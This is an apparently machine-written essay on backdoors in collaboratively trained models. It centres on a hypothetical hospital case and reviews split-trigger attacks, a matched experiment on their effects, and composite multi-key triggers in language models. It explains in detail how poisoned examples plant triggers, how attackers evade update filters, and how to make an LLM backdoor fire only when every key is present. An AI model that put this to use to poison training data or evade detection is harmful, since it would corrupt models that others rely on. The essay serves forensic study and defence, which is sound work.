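# Backdoors split across several contributors and the limits of per-source blame

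## Backdoors, pooled training data and the question of who caused one

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when an input carries a chosen signal. On every other input the model works as its owners expect. Investigators at least know where to start when one company collects all the data and trains the model itself, but they may not when several parties contribute to the model.

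Suppose four hospitals, A, B, C and D, want a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into harmless and suspicious. No hospital has enough photographs of its own, and the law forbids them to share patients' pictures, so they train the model jointly with a method that keeps each hospital's pictures private. The model tests well and goes into use. Months later a dermatologist notices that it labels any photograph with a small blue dot in the corner "harmless", whatever the lesion looks like. The model learned this in training, and the hospitals want to know whose data was responsible. The case is invented, but *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, cites an earlier demonstration of a backdoor in a skin-lesion classifier.

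### How a backdoor gets into a model

The standard small example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used a network that recognises handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues added copies of some digits to the training images, each with a small bright mark in the corner and a wrong label, so that a marked 3, for instance, was labelled 4. These copies are poisoned examples, which are training examples that someone has altered or written to plant unwanted behaviour. The mark is the trigger, the signal that activates the backdoor. After training, the network gave more than 99% of marked test digits the wrong label it had been trained to give them. Its average error on unmarked digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network without the backdoor.

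Testing tends to miss a backdoor because a test set of ordinary images contains no triggers, and the two networks perform alike on such images, as the second pair of numbers shows. Gu and his co-authors found filters in the network's first layer that seemed only to detect the mark. They also planted a backdoor in a detector of American traffic signs, which then misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with a certain sticker as speed-limit signs. The detector also misread a real stop sign near their office that had a yellow Post-it note on it.

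The usual measure of a backdoor's strength is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review of backdoors that several attackers plant together, define it in a way that amounts to

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[\, f(x \oplus g) = y^* \;\middle|\; y \neq y^* \,\right]$$

where $f$ is the trained model, $x$ a test input whose true label is $y$, $x \oplus g$ the same input with the trigger $g$ added, and $y^*$ the output the attacker wants. The condition $y \neq y^*$ matters more than it seems to. Say the hospitals test 1,000 photographs, of which 600 show harmless lesions, and add the blue dot to all of them. A perfectly honest model would call about 600 of them "harmless", and the attack would appear to succeed 60% of the time although nobody had planted anything. So the test should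 use only the 400 suspicious lesions. If 380 of those come back as "harmless", the attack success rate is 95%. An honest model that misses 20 of the 400 scores 5%, so the floor is low but not zero.

### Two ways of pooling without showing the data

In the digit experiment, a single malicious trainer controlled the whole process, so only that trainer could have caused the backdoor. The hospitals' case differs because of how they pool, and two pooling arrangements are relevant.

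McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning at Google with the data on people's phones in mind. Training runs in rounds. A central server sends the current model to some or all of the contributors (the literature calls them clients). Each contributor trains its copy on its own data and sends back the changed copy, and the server averages the copies:

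$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}$ is the list of the shared model's parameters after round $t$, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is contributor $k$'s version after its local training, $n_k$ is the number of examples $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total across all contributors. A hospital with 4,000 of 10,000 photographs gets 40% of the weight. Nguyen and her co-authors point out that a malicious contributor can gain influence by overstating the size of its dataset.

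Studies of attacks often write the same step in terms of changes. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, have the server take the shared model $G_t$, compute how far each of $m$ selected contributors has moved its local copy $L_{t+1}^{i}$ away from it, and add the average movement:

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_{t+1}^{i} - G_t\right)$$

The server chooses the step size $\eta$, and every contributor counts equally. The difference in brackets is contributor $i$'s model update, which is all the server receives. In the original design, the server need not store an update after applying it. McMahan's group also noted that the averaging does not depend on knowing who sent which update, so contributors could send theirs through an anonymising network. Both features protect privacy but remove evidence that could help trace a backdoor to its source.

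Later systems often add secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the combined update. *FedAttr* (2026), a method for tracing behaviour in a federated language model to individual clients, was motivated by this restriction, because the existing approaches all need to see each client's update directly.

The other arrangement brings the data together but keeps it unreadable, using one of two main techniques. The first, secure multi-party computation, lets several parties jointly compute a function of their inputs while learning nothing beyond what the result reveals. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual form for machine learning. Each data owner splits its records into shares that are meaningless on their own and distributes them among a small number of servers. The servers train the model on the shares, and the finished model can also remain split.

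Trusted hardware is the alternative. A trusted execution environment is an isolated region of a processor that keeps code and data confidential and unmodified even if an attacker controls the operating system. Before relying on it, a remote party can check which program is running inside, which is called attestation. The drawback is speed, since most of the widely available environments run on ordinary processors, not on the graphics chips that do most of the computation in training, and running the whole training of a large model inside one is often impractical, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026). Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018), in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, avoided this by keeping only the first layers of the network in the protected region. This slowed training on their test network by 6% to 22%, depending on how many layers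 they protected.

### Why hidden data creates a demand for tracing

An engineer who holds all the training data can remove whatever seems odd before training, but the hospitals cannot do this because nobody is allowed to look at the pooled data. Rose and her co-authors point out that the usual methods of cleaning a dataset do not carry over directly to secure computation, and that the checks that do work on hidden inputs stop only some kinds of poisoning. *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* describes a general tradeoff in which secure pooling improves privacy but reduces robustness, because a malicious participant can influence the model covertly.

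If poisoned data cannot be kept out, the parties may at least be able to trace it afterwards, and the prospect of being traced may deter some attackers. The CalTrain researchers described the conflict between confidentiality and accountability as a paradox, and their system was an early attempt to provide both. While the data is inside the protected hardware, the system stores each training example's fingerprint (the network's internal representation of the example), its label, its source and a cryptographic hash of the original. When a user reports a wrong prediction, the system finds the training examples with the same label and the closest fingerprints, and looks up their sources. Only those contributors then have to hand over the originals, and the hashes show whether they have handed over the right ones. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes a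 comparable system for secure computation, which cryptographically links training, later use and audit.

By the time the dermatologist notices the blue dot, hospital B may have left the project, or a privacy law may have obliged it to delete the photographs. Rose's group therefore requires any such system to have records made during training. The group also warns plainly that an error can have legal consequences for an innocent data owner, and acknowledges that a malicious user of the model could submit misleading reports to incriminate someone.

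### What "who is to blame?" runs together

The hospitals are asking at least three questions: whose data changed the model, whose data somebody altered, and who acted wrongly. The answers can differ, although often one name will answer all three, as people tend to expect. A method that settles one question may have little bearing on the others.

In an experiment with CalTrain, data that nobody had tampered with appeared to contribute to a model's error. Its designers took a face-recognition model with a known backdoor, which classified any face bearing a certain stamp as the actor A.J. Buckley, and looked up the training images whose fingerprints were closest to those of some stamped test photographs. For a stamped photograph of the actress Eleanor Tomlinson, the nine closest included poisoned images and three pictures of women that the original public dataset wrongly labelled as Buckley.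 Of the 1,000 images that dataset listed for him, 24.3% were mislabelled and only 49.7% were correct pictures of him (the other links were dead). The researchers concluded that the poisoned and the mislabelled images had both caused the error. That is a reasonable inference, but they did not retrain the model without the three pictures to test it, and closeness of fingerprints is only indirect evidence of cause. Still, a contributor who had supplied the public dataset in good faith would have turned up in the search alongside the attacker.

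Altered data can also have almost no effect. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested a defence called FLTrust, in which the server computes an update from data it trusts and gives less weight to contributors whose updates point in a different direction. With that defence, the attack success rate stayed near zero until every client was malicious. If a hospital poisoned its photographs while at least one other client was honest, it would not have caused a backdoor, but few people would call it blameless. Finding altered data is also different from finding a bad contributor, since 80% of each malicious client's data in the backdoor test was clean.

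Finding whose data caused a backdoor does not show how that contributor behaved. The CalTrain threat model includes contributors who poison their data on purpose, contributors who are careless about labels, and honest contributors whose machines an outsider has broken into. If an intruder added the blue dots to hospital B's photographs, then B's data changed the model, but B is a victim. One might still hold B responsible for weak security, but that is a judgement about B's duties, which no measurement on the model can settle.

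### A notation for the causal question

Whose data changed the model is the question that training experiments can address, and cooperative game theory provides a convenient notation for it. Let $S$ be any set of contributors, and let the coalition value $v(S)$ be the strength of the backdoor when only the contributors in $S$ take part in training. The natural measure of strength is the attack success rate with the complete trigger. Since training involves chance, $v(S)$ is best understood as an average over repeated runs.

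In the hospital case, the dermatologist happened to discover that $v(\{A,B,C,D\}) = 0.95$. If D is honest, $v(\{D\})$ should be around 0.05, the rate at which a model without a backdoor makes the same mistake. The other values are unknown. Measuring each one takes at least one training run, on data that nobody is allowed to see and that some contributors may no longer have. Four contributors form 16 possible sets, and thirty form more than a billion.

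Lian and colleagues use a similar-looking expression, $\mathrm{ASR}_w(S)$, in which $S$ is a set of trigger pieces that the experimenter adds to test inputs while the trained model stays fixed. In $v(S)$, $S$ is instead the set of people who trained the model, and the test stays fixed.

Blaming one contributor for a backdoor makes sense most easily if each contributor has an effect of its own, which does not depend on who else took part. Written out in full, that is

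$$v(S) = v_0 + \sum_{i \in S} e_i$$

where $v_0$ is the floor (0.05 in the example) and $e_i$ is the amount that contributor $i$ adds. If hospital C alone planted the blue dot, then $e_C = 0.90$, the other three effects are zero, and every comparison gives the same verdict. Adding C to any group raises the value by 0.90, and taking C out lowers it by 0.90. It then makes no difference whether an investigator retrains without one suspect (the remove-one test) or trains with one suspect and the honest data (the add-one test).

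Tracing tools rarely assume this equation outright, but they tend to assume something similar. UTrace gives every data owner a responsibility score, ranks the owners, and accuses those above a threshold. The scores rest on the assumption that, to a first approximation, each training example pushes the model towards or away from the bad output, and that harmless examples do not push hard enough towards it to produce it, so the poisoned ones must push harder. This assumption is weaker than the equation above because effects need not add up exactly, but it still requires that a source's guilt be visible in that source. Per-client shares of influence rest on a similar idea, and they are not very stable. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) examined image classifiers with ten clients and found that the shares shift when one client is malicious.

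The averaging rule makes the assumption look safer than it is, because the server's new parameters in each round are a weighted sum with one term per contributor. But the model's behaviour is not a sum of the contributors' behaviours. McMahan and colleagues averaged the parameters of two digit recognisers that had started from the same initialisation and trained on different small samples, and the average did much better on the full training set than either original. When the two had started from different initialisations, averaging produced a bad model. You could not predict either result by examining the two originals separately.

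Contributions also mix across rounds, because each contributor starts every round from a model that already contains everyone's earlier updates. *FedAttr* tests methods for identifying clients that trained on text with a hidden statistical watermark. One comparison method, which could inspect individual updates directly, wrongly flagged 57.1% of the innocent clients, probably because the shared model had picked up the watermark in earlier rounds and passed it on to all of them.

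All of this can happen even if no attacker is trying to defeat attribution. But some attacks do divide the work among contributors. Xie and colleagues gave each malicious contributor only a piece of the trigger, so the complete trigger that the model responded to appeared in nobody's training data. If the blue dot had got into the hospitals' model that way, searching all four collections for photographs with the whole dot would find nothing.

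## Splitting a trigger among several contributors

Most later work on split triggers starts from the distributed backdoor attack of Xie and colleagues. They assumed an attacker who fully controls several contributors and can alter those contributors' data and training, but cannot change the server's averaging rule or anyone else's training.

### One trigger in four pieces

Their experiment with handwritten digits shows how the attack works. The attackers choose a complete trigger, four short white bars in the top left corner of the image, and the wrong answer they want, "2". They give one bar to each of four malicious contributors. Each contributor adds its bar to some of its training images, labels those images 2, leaves the rest alone, and trains its copy of the model on the mixture. The server averages these updates with the honest ones as in any other round. After training, the attackers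 test the shared model on images with all four bars. The model classifies most of them as 2, even though no contributor trained on an image with the complete trigger.

Xie and colleagues ran the attack on four datasets. Three contain images: the MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). In each image experiment, 100 contributors held the data, ten trained in each round, and four were malicious. The fourth dataset was a table of about 1.8 million loans from Lending Club, an American lender, which they divided by state among 51 contributors. The trigger there was a set of unusual values, rather than a visible mark, in six columns that an honest model hardly used, and each of three malicious contributors altered two of the columns.

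For comparison, they trained models in which a single malicious contributor used the complete trigger. They altered almost the same total number of pixels (or table entries) in both attacks, which they considered the fair way to compare them.

The experiments used two attack schedules. When all the malicious contributors took part in every round, the split trigger had a higher attack success rate than the undivided one on all four datasets. In the other schedule, each malicious contributor attacked only once, with an update enlarged so that averaging would not cancel it. On the digits dataset, the four contributors with pieces of the trigger attacked in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single attacker with the whole trigger attacked in round 18. Both backdoors worked well at first, but the honest updates that followed weakened them at different speeds. Fifty rounds later, the split backdoor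 still had an attack success rate of 89%, compared with 21% for the single attacker's backdoor.

Xie and colleagues also tested the pieces one at a time, and the complete trigger always worked better than any single piece. In one demonstration, they added each of four bars separately to a picture of a 4, and the model answered "4" every time. With all four bars, it answered "2". A heat map, which marks the parts of an image that count most towards an answer, highlighted the area around the corner only when the complete trigger was present. Pictures of an 8 and a 5 gave the same result. The researchers described each piece as a weak attack by itself and took this as a sign of the method's stealth, but they noted that only some of the pieces had low success rates.

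If the pieces really are harmless alone, it is hard to blame any single source, because each of the four contributors could truthfully tell an investigator that its own data did no harm by itself. Whether the pieces are harmless is an empirical question that nobody checked carefully for several years.

### What later attacks divided

In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also split the trigger, but gave the malicious contributors overlapping subsets of its pieces. A trigger with four pieces has 14 subsets that are neither empty nor complete (four single pieces, six pairs and four triples), so their design needs 14 malicious contributors. They matched the number of altered pixels to that of the 2020 attack and measured both backdoors 120 rounds after the last poisoned update. On the digits, the new attack had a success rate of 99.5%, compared with 64.6% for the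 2020 attack. The rates were 79.5% and 70.7% on CIFAR-10, and 57.8% and 1.0% on a set of German traffic signs.

With 14 contributors who each act once, the poison also arrives over 14 rounds instead of four, and Liu's team tested the effect of this longer exposure. When they stretched the 2020 attack over 14 rounds with its original four contributors, the backdoor lasted longer. When they used 14 contributors over 14 rounds, the results varied by dataset. They credited their gain partly to the richer pieces and partly to the longer exposure, and called the effect of spreading the poison over more contributors uncertain.

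Lian and colleagues describe several others in their 2026 review, which covers nineteen such attacks. One borrows from secret sharing, a cryptographic way of dividing a secret so that a sufficient number of holders can rebuild it. Each of $n$ contributors gets $m$ neighbouring pieces of the trigger, with overlaps, so that any $n-m+1$ contributors together hold all of it. With four contributors and two pieces each, any three are enough, so the attack can survive one contributor dropping out or refusing to cooperate.

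Attacks on models that classify graphs, such as diagrams of molecules, split the trigger into small subgraphs. One study found that each contributor's subgraph could work as well as the complete trigger. For data that records events over time, another attack gives each malicious contributor a different time slice of the recording. The model could lose this backdoor if the server selected the attackers only early in training.

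In some of the attacks in the review, colluding contributors all use the same complete trigger instead of splitting it, and coordinate only their updates. One such scheme shrinks each malicious update but keeps their sum the same, so the effect on the shared model is unchanged. An investigator who compares updates one by one would see less sign of the attack in each.

*DBA-DFL* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applied the attack to networks without a central server, where each contributor averages its model with those of its neighbours. A poisoned update weakens as it passes through a chain of honest neighbours, so the attack's success depended heavily on the malicious contributors' positions in the network. Blame is harder to assign in this setting because there is no single shared model, and the same poisoned data can strongly affect one contributor's model while barely affecting another's.

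In the same experiment, the attack with the complete trigger did better than the plain split one when ten of the 40 contributors were malicious and the number of altered pixels was equal. The researchers remarked that this goes against the motivation for the distributed attack. They then designed an improved attack that beat both, but did not ask whether the motivation had been sound in the original setting.

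### Why four against one is a confounded comparison

Lian and colleagues argue that the 89% and 21% do not measure the effect of splitting, because the attacks also differed in their number of malicious contributors. The split attack used four, and the comparison attack used one. Four contributors send the server four poisoned updates, which together carry more weight in the average. Splitting and the number of malicious contributors are therefore confounded, meaning that they vary together and the result cannot show which is responsible.

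Even when a split attack and a single-attacker attack alter the same number of pixels, the split attack can use more mislabeled images. If four contributors each add a quarter of the trigger to as many images as the single attacker poisons, together they alter about the same number of pixels but poison four times as many images. The model learns from the false label on every one of those images.

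Some of the 2020 results already suggested this. Xie and colleagues tested their attack against FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to contributors whose updates resemble one another over time. By round 30 on the digits, the split attack had a success rate of 91.55% and the single attacker 2.91%. Their explanation was that the four malicious contributors could have more total weight than the single one. On the digits, each of the four kept nearly full weight, for a total of 3.98, against 1.00 for the single attacker. This advantage comes from having more attackers, so four contributors with the complete trigger might have had it too. Their updates might also have been more alike, which would have reduced their weight, but the experiment did not include them.

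In an appendix, Xie and colleagues let the single attacker take part as often as the four contributors to the split attack did together, with proportionately less poison each time. When they lowered the share of poisoned examples, the split attack did better on the loan and digit datasets, and the single attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. When they shrank the attacker's dataset instead, the split attack lasted longer on all three image datasets. They thought this setup was not entirely fair, because the single attacker acted four times while each contributor with a piece of the trigger acted once. That objection is reasonable if the question is what a given attacker can achieve, but for measuring what splitting contributes, this comparison is closer to the right one than the comparison in the main text.

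Most later work used the original comparison. Lian and colleagues found that none of the nineteen studies compared attackers using a split trigger with the same attackers using the complete trigger. They also examined fifteen peer-reviewed papers that use the 2020 attack as a test case, mainly for defences, and none reported whether single pieces of the trigger still worked.

### The matched experiment

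Lian and colleagues therefore ran the missing comparison. They simulated 100 contributors, of whom ten trained in each round, and used simple averaging. The attackers were active for a fixed period, and 100 honest rounds followed. The runs were paired, meaning that within each repetition every version of the attack had the same contributors, division of the data and order of selection. Any two versions therefore differed only in the number of attackers or in how they divided the trigger.

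The table gives the results for one configuration, CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image network. The server picked contributors at random, and each figure is an average over five repetitions.

| Attackers and what each used | Attack success rate when the attackers left | After 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, complete trigger | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| Four attackers, complete trigger | 87.0% | 53.2% |
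| Four attackers, one piece each | 86.4% | 43.6% |
| Four attackers, two overlapping pieces each | 88.4% | 56.6% |

Four attackers with the complete trigger gain 35.5 points over one, and splitting the trigger among those four lowers that gain by 0.6 points. The usual comparison, between one attacker with the complete trigger and four with pieces, would attribute the remaining 34.9 points to splitting, although they come from the additional attackers. After 100 honest rounds, that comparison still shows a gain of 26.4 points, which combines a gain of 36.0 from the additional attackers with a loss of 9.6 from the split.

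The study included 875 runs. The main experiment had 510, of which 20 failed, and covered three image datasets with two networks each. The other 365 runs later tested particular explanations. Adding attackers helped in every repetition of all 30 comparisons, with average gains between 7.5 and 83.4 points. The largest gain came from using 14 attackers instead of one.

The effect of splitting was smaller and had no consistent direction. When the split and complete triggers had the same opportunity for tuning, it ranged from −16.5 to +18.5 points. On two small networks, the split trigger at first trailed by as much as 56.1 points. Lian and colleagues had set the attackers' local training to the shortest length that worked for the complete trigger, and the pieces of the split trigger needed longer. When each version could use the best of three training lengths, the split trigger led by 0.8 to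 8.7 points on those networks.

Much of the remaining variation depended on where the pieces sat in the image. The losses came mostly from the compact arrangement used in 2020. With the pieces in the corners of the image, the split trigger did better than the complete one in every repetition on CIFAR-10 with both networks, on a greyscale version of it and on traffic signs. But Xie and colleagues had found that their attack did poorly with the pieces in the corners, which they thought might be because the network's local filters could not connect distant marks. Among other differences between the two experiments, each malicious contributor in 2020 acted once with an enlarged update, while most of the newer runs had repeated, ordinary updates. I would not treat either result as a general rule about placement. The corner arrangement also did worse by about 63 points on the two small networks,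 but the range above leaves this out because Lian and colleagues did not repeat that test with longer local training.

An image with one piece of a split trigger has a quarter as many altered pixels as an image with the complete trigger, so an experimenter comparing the two can match the number of poisoned images or the total number of altered pixels, but not both. Lian and colleagues ran both comparisons. When they used the compact arrangement and matched the altered pixels, splitting showed no consistent advantage or disadvantage.

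Lian and colleagues also tested a schedule close to the original, in which four attackers inject enlarged updates one after another. After 100 honest rounds, the split backdoor kept 8.5 points more than a single attacker who injected once, which reproduces the 2020 finding. But four attackers who each used the complete trigger kept 22.8 points more than that single attacker, and one attacker who injected the complete trigger four times came within 6.1 points of those four attackers. They concluded that the advantage comes from injecting four times, not from splitting the trigger into four pieces.

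The 14-subset design of Liu and colleagues did somewhat better. In every repetition, it outperformed 14 attackers who all used the complete trigger. On CIFAR-10, its lead was 1.0 point at the end of the attack and 9.1 points after 100 honest rounds. On a dataset of clothing images, the corresponding leads were 0.2 and 1.9 points. Having 14 attackers at all added between 48.7 and 83.4 points in the same tests.

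Splitting the trigger did not hide the attackers from filters either. On CIFAR-10, against three defences that screen or reweight individual updates, the complete trigger succeeded 9.4% to 27.7% of the time and the split trigger only 3.0% to 8.8%. One of the three, the trusted-data defence FLTrust, accepted 63.5% of the updates from attackers with the complete trigger and 58.2% of those from attackers with pieces. So split triggers' reputation for stealth also seems to come partly from the unequal comparison.

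Lian and colleagues' experiments answer their question much better than the earlier studies do, and the effect of additional attackers is large and never changes sign. The scope is narrow, however. Every experiment used small patches in classified images, simple averaging in training, and four pieces, and none tested graphs, time slices or text. They ran each configuration five times. By chance alone, all five runs would agree in direction one time in 16, so they report ranges and counts of signs instead of claiming statistical significance. They added all 365 of the later runs after they knew the main results, and they label them exploratory. They also corrected an error in their code that affected some of the defence tests on CIFAR-10, and reran those tests. The paper is a preprint, and I have more confidence in its main finding about numbers of attackers than in its finding about placement.

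### What a model learns from pieces

The matched runs also made it possible to check the claim that pieces are weak alone. Lian and colleagues took each finished model and tested it with all 15 possible combinations of the four pieces. They then sorted the models with definitions that are worth having in full. In $\mathrm{ASR}_w(S)$, as before, $S$ is the set of pieces on the test images, and $[k]$ is the set of all $k$ pieces. A model shows necessary composition if

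$$\mathrm{ASR}_w([k]) \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{S \subsetneq [k]} \mathrm{ASR}_w(S) \le \epsilon$$

where $\tau$ is a high threshold and $\epsilon$ a low one. They used 80% and 20%. In words, the complete trigger works at least 80% of the time, and no incomplete set of pieces works more than 20% of the time.

The pieces are independently effective if at least one of them reaches the high threshold alone. A model shows partial composition if it responds to the complete trigger but fits neither description. If the complete trigger stays below 80%, the model counts as not implanted.

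There were 60 models for each way of dividing the trigger, from six combinations of dataset and network.

| What each of the four attackers used | All pieces necessary | Partial | One piece is enough | Not implanted | Best single piece as a share of complete-trigger success (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One piece | 0 | 24 | 19 | 17 | 0.86 |
| Two overlapping pieces | 0 | 51 | 5 | 4 | 0.62 |
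| Complete trigger | 0 | 57 | 0 | 3 | 0.19 |

None of the 60 models that learned from single pieces needed all four. In 19 of them, one piece produced the attacker's answer at least 80% of the time. At the median, the best piece had 86% of the complete trigger's success rate, and adding the other three raised the rate by only 13.2 points. In models trained with the complete trigger, the best piece had 19% of its success rate, and the other three added 76.0 points. Lian and colleagues conclude that a split attack teaches the model several partly working triggers rather than one composite trigger.

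The categories are coarse. "Partial" covers everything from a model whose best incomplete set barely passes 20% to one whose best single piece falls just short of 80%. The second kind seems to have been common. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-11, another standard image network, no split-trained model qualified as independent, but the best piece's success rate was a median of 89% of the complete trigger's. A model classed as "not implanted" can still contain a backdoor. Four of the ten VGG-11 models were in that class, although the complete trigger's average success rate was 75.4% under random selection and 87.2% when the attackers took part in every round. Another 12 of the 17 models in the class came from the two small networks, on which the attackers had trained too briefly for the pieces to take hold.

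This conflicts only partly with the 2020 description of the pieces as weak. Both groups found that the complete trigger does better than any piece. Their measurements also differ, because Lian and colleagues report the best of the four pieces, and the other three may have done much worse. Xie and colleagues had also described low success for some of the pieces. But the inference from a few digits that an individual piece cannot change the model's answer does not hold, at least for patches on images. The heat maps from Xie and colleagues came from one model at one moment in training, and I would give more weight to a measurement across 60 models.

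A single piece of the trigger should work alone because each malicious contributor trains on images that pair its own bar with the label 2, so its update pushes the model to treat that bar as a sign of a 2. Nothing in its data teaches the model to require the other bars. A backdoor that activates only when every bar is present needs some training that penalises responses to partial triggers, and the 2020 method has none.

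### What this means for blaming a contributor with a piece

Suppose that hospitals A, B and C had each put a third of the blue dot on some photographs of suspicious lesions and labelled them harmless. An investigator who searched for the whole dot that the dermatologist had reported would miss them. Searching for any odd blue mark on a falsely labelled photograph would find the altered photographs from all three hospitals, if somebody had permission to look. The split would not change the answer to whose data somebody had altered.

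Hospital A also could not safely claim that its third of the dot had no effect. In the matched experiment, a single piece often had most of the complete trigger's effect. No single party supplied the complete trigger, but saying that no single party supplied the backdoor is misleading, because at least one party usually supplied enough for a slightly weaker backdoor of its own.

There are two reasons to be careful about using this result to accuse a particular hospital. The median of 0.86 is for the best of four pieces, and hospital A may have held one of the others. Also, Lian and colleagues measured the response to each piece in a model that all four attackers had trained. The four pieces were identical bars in slightly different places, all paired with the same wrong label, so the model's response to one bar may be partly due to images that carried the others. Finding out what A's piece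 did would require training a model with A's poisoned data but without B's and C's.

The large gap between 0.86 and 0.19 suggests a check that needs no access to anyone's data. The hospitals could cover parts of the blue dot on test photographs and see how the model responds to the rest. A strong response to a fragment would be some evidence that the training data contained fragments, and a weak response would suggest that some contributor had used the whole dot. Lian and colleagues did not try this as a forensic test. It would have limits even in their own setting, because models that had learned the complete trigger almost perfectly could also respond strongly to single pieces. A real investigator would also not know how the attackers had divided the dot, and the test would not show which hospital held which fragment.

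The number of contributors does not reliably show how much each one did to create a backdoor. In the repetition of the 2020 schedule, one attacker who injected four times did almost as well as four who injected once, so the number of poisoned updates mattered more than the number of parties who sent them. A server also may not know whether four accounts belong to four parties. If hospital A had taken part in three times as many rounds as hospital B, blaming them equally would misstate their effects on the model.

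The simple sum from the previous section, in which each contributor adds a fixed amount to the backdoor, fails even when every attacker uses the complete trigger. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, one such attacker raised the attack success rate to 51.5%. Four identical attackers raised it to 87.0%, while the sum would give close to 200%. The later attackers must therefore have added much less than the first, although all four did the same thing.

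An investigator of the split trigger would most want a remove-one test, which retrains the model with three of the four pieces and tests it with the complete trigger. None of the matched runs left out exactly one of the contributors with pieces. The closest substitutes are the tests with incomplete sets of pieces, but these remove a piece only from the test image, after the model has already been trained on it.

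## Backdoors that work only when every part is present

None of the 60 image models that learned from separate pieces of a trigger needed all four pieces. Researchers have built backdoors that do need every part, in language models and in models that users assemble from separately trained components. In most of these experiments, one team acting as a single attacker designed all the parts, which limits what the experiments show about blame among several contributors.

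### Triggers with several keys

Many backdoors in language models respond to a word or phrase. If the trigger is one common word, ordinary users will sometimes type it and set off the backdoor, which might expose it. An attacker can reduce this risk by requiring several words or conditions, which this literature calls keys. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a study of backdoors that make AI agents pass on private data, tested both kinds of trigger on 5,000 ordinary queries. One-word triggers went off on about 1% of them, and triggers of two or more words on 0.3% or fewer. The attack succeeded more than 94% of the time in every configuration.

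Those figures do not show that the model needed every word, because ordinary queries rarely contain most of a trigger. *LoRAScan* (2026), a method for detecting backdoors in add-ons to language models, distinguishes multi-trigger backdoors, which any one of several signals can activate, from composite backdoors, which activate only when all the signals are present.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can learn a backdoor that works only when every part of the trigger is present. Each prompt combined an instruction, such as a request to name the emotion in a sentence, with an input, such as the sentence itself. The trigger was a pair of common words, one in the instruction and one in the input. To plant the backdoor, they trained the model on examples that had both words and the attacker's answer, and on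 examples that had only one of the words and the correct answer.

The all-key examples teach the model the backdoor, but by themselves they may teach it too broadly. Every example with either word also has the attacker's answer, so the data doesn't show whether one word is enough or both are needed. The some-key examples show that one word alone changes nothing. With $n$ keys, the attacker has $2^n - 2$ incomplete combinations to cover, which is two for a pair of keys and 14 for four.

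At first, even with training examples that covered the incomplete combinations, the model also gave the attacker's answer when both words were in the same part of the prompt, although no training example had them there together. Huang and colleagues then added examples that had the words in the wrong places and gave the correct answer.

The table gives their results on the emotion task for the smallest and largest versions they tested of LLaMA, an open language model. The false activation rate is how often the model gives the attacker's answer when a key is missing or misplaced, leaving out test prompts for which that answer is correct. They tested seven arrangements of missing or misplaced keys, and the table gives the highest rate.

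| Model | Poisoned examples in training | Attack success rate with both keys in place | Highest false activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 16.5% | 3.0% |
| LLaMA-7B | Few | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Ten times as many | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| LLaMA-30B | None | 16.1% | 1.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | Few | 50.8% | 39.4% |
| LLaMA-30B | Ten times as many | 100.0% | 1.2% |

The models without a backdoor have a success rate of about 16% because that rate includes sentences for which the attacker's answer was correct anyway. With enough poisoned examples, both models almost always gave the attacker's answer to the complete trigger, and incomplete triggers caused no more errors than a clean model makes. With few poisoned examples, the larger model gave the attacker's answer to one key alone nearly as often as to both.

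Another of their tests comes closer to isolating the effect of the some-key examples. Using a different model, GPT-J, they kept the number of all-key examples fixed and varied the number of some-key examples. One key alone activated the backdoor 3.4% of the time when there were equal numbers of each kind, but 35.1% of the time when there were half as many some-key examples. This is good evidence that a model learns to require every key because some of its training data penalises responses to incomplete triggers.

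Some keys can matter more than others. When one key was a word and the other a red patch on an image, the patch alone almost never activated the backdoor, but in some cases the word alone did so more than 60% of the time. Training was also unstable. As the number of poisoned examples grew, LLaMA-30B's attack success rate fell from 96.5% to 50.3% and then rose to 100%. Huang's team suspected that the model sometimes learned too much from the examples containing only some of the keys and stopped responding to the keys at all.

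Later researchers required other kinds of condition. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, spread the trigger over two turns of a conversation, so that the model would misbehave only after two chosen topics had both come up. The attack success rate was over 90% on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and stayed above 60% after further safety training. Their term "distributed triggers" refers to triggers spread over turns of a conversation, not over contributors. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) required both a word and a minimum prompt length. Its training data included examples with neither condition, only the word, only the length, and both, and only the examples with both had the malicious output. The model tended to respond to the word regardless of length, so the researchers had to choose the examples carefully to teach it both conditions.

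### If two contributors wrote the two kinds of example

Huang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the whole training set, and none of the experiments above divided the all-key and some-key examples between contributors. What follows is inferred from their results and was not tested in these studies.

The trigger in the hospitals' model might have been a blue dot together with a red one. Hospital A supplied photographs of suspicious lesions with both dots, labelled "harmless". Hospital B supplied photographs with only one dot, labelled correctly.

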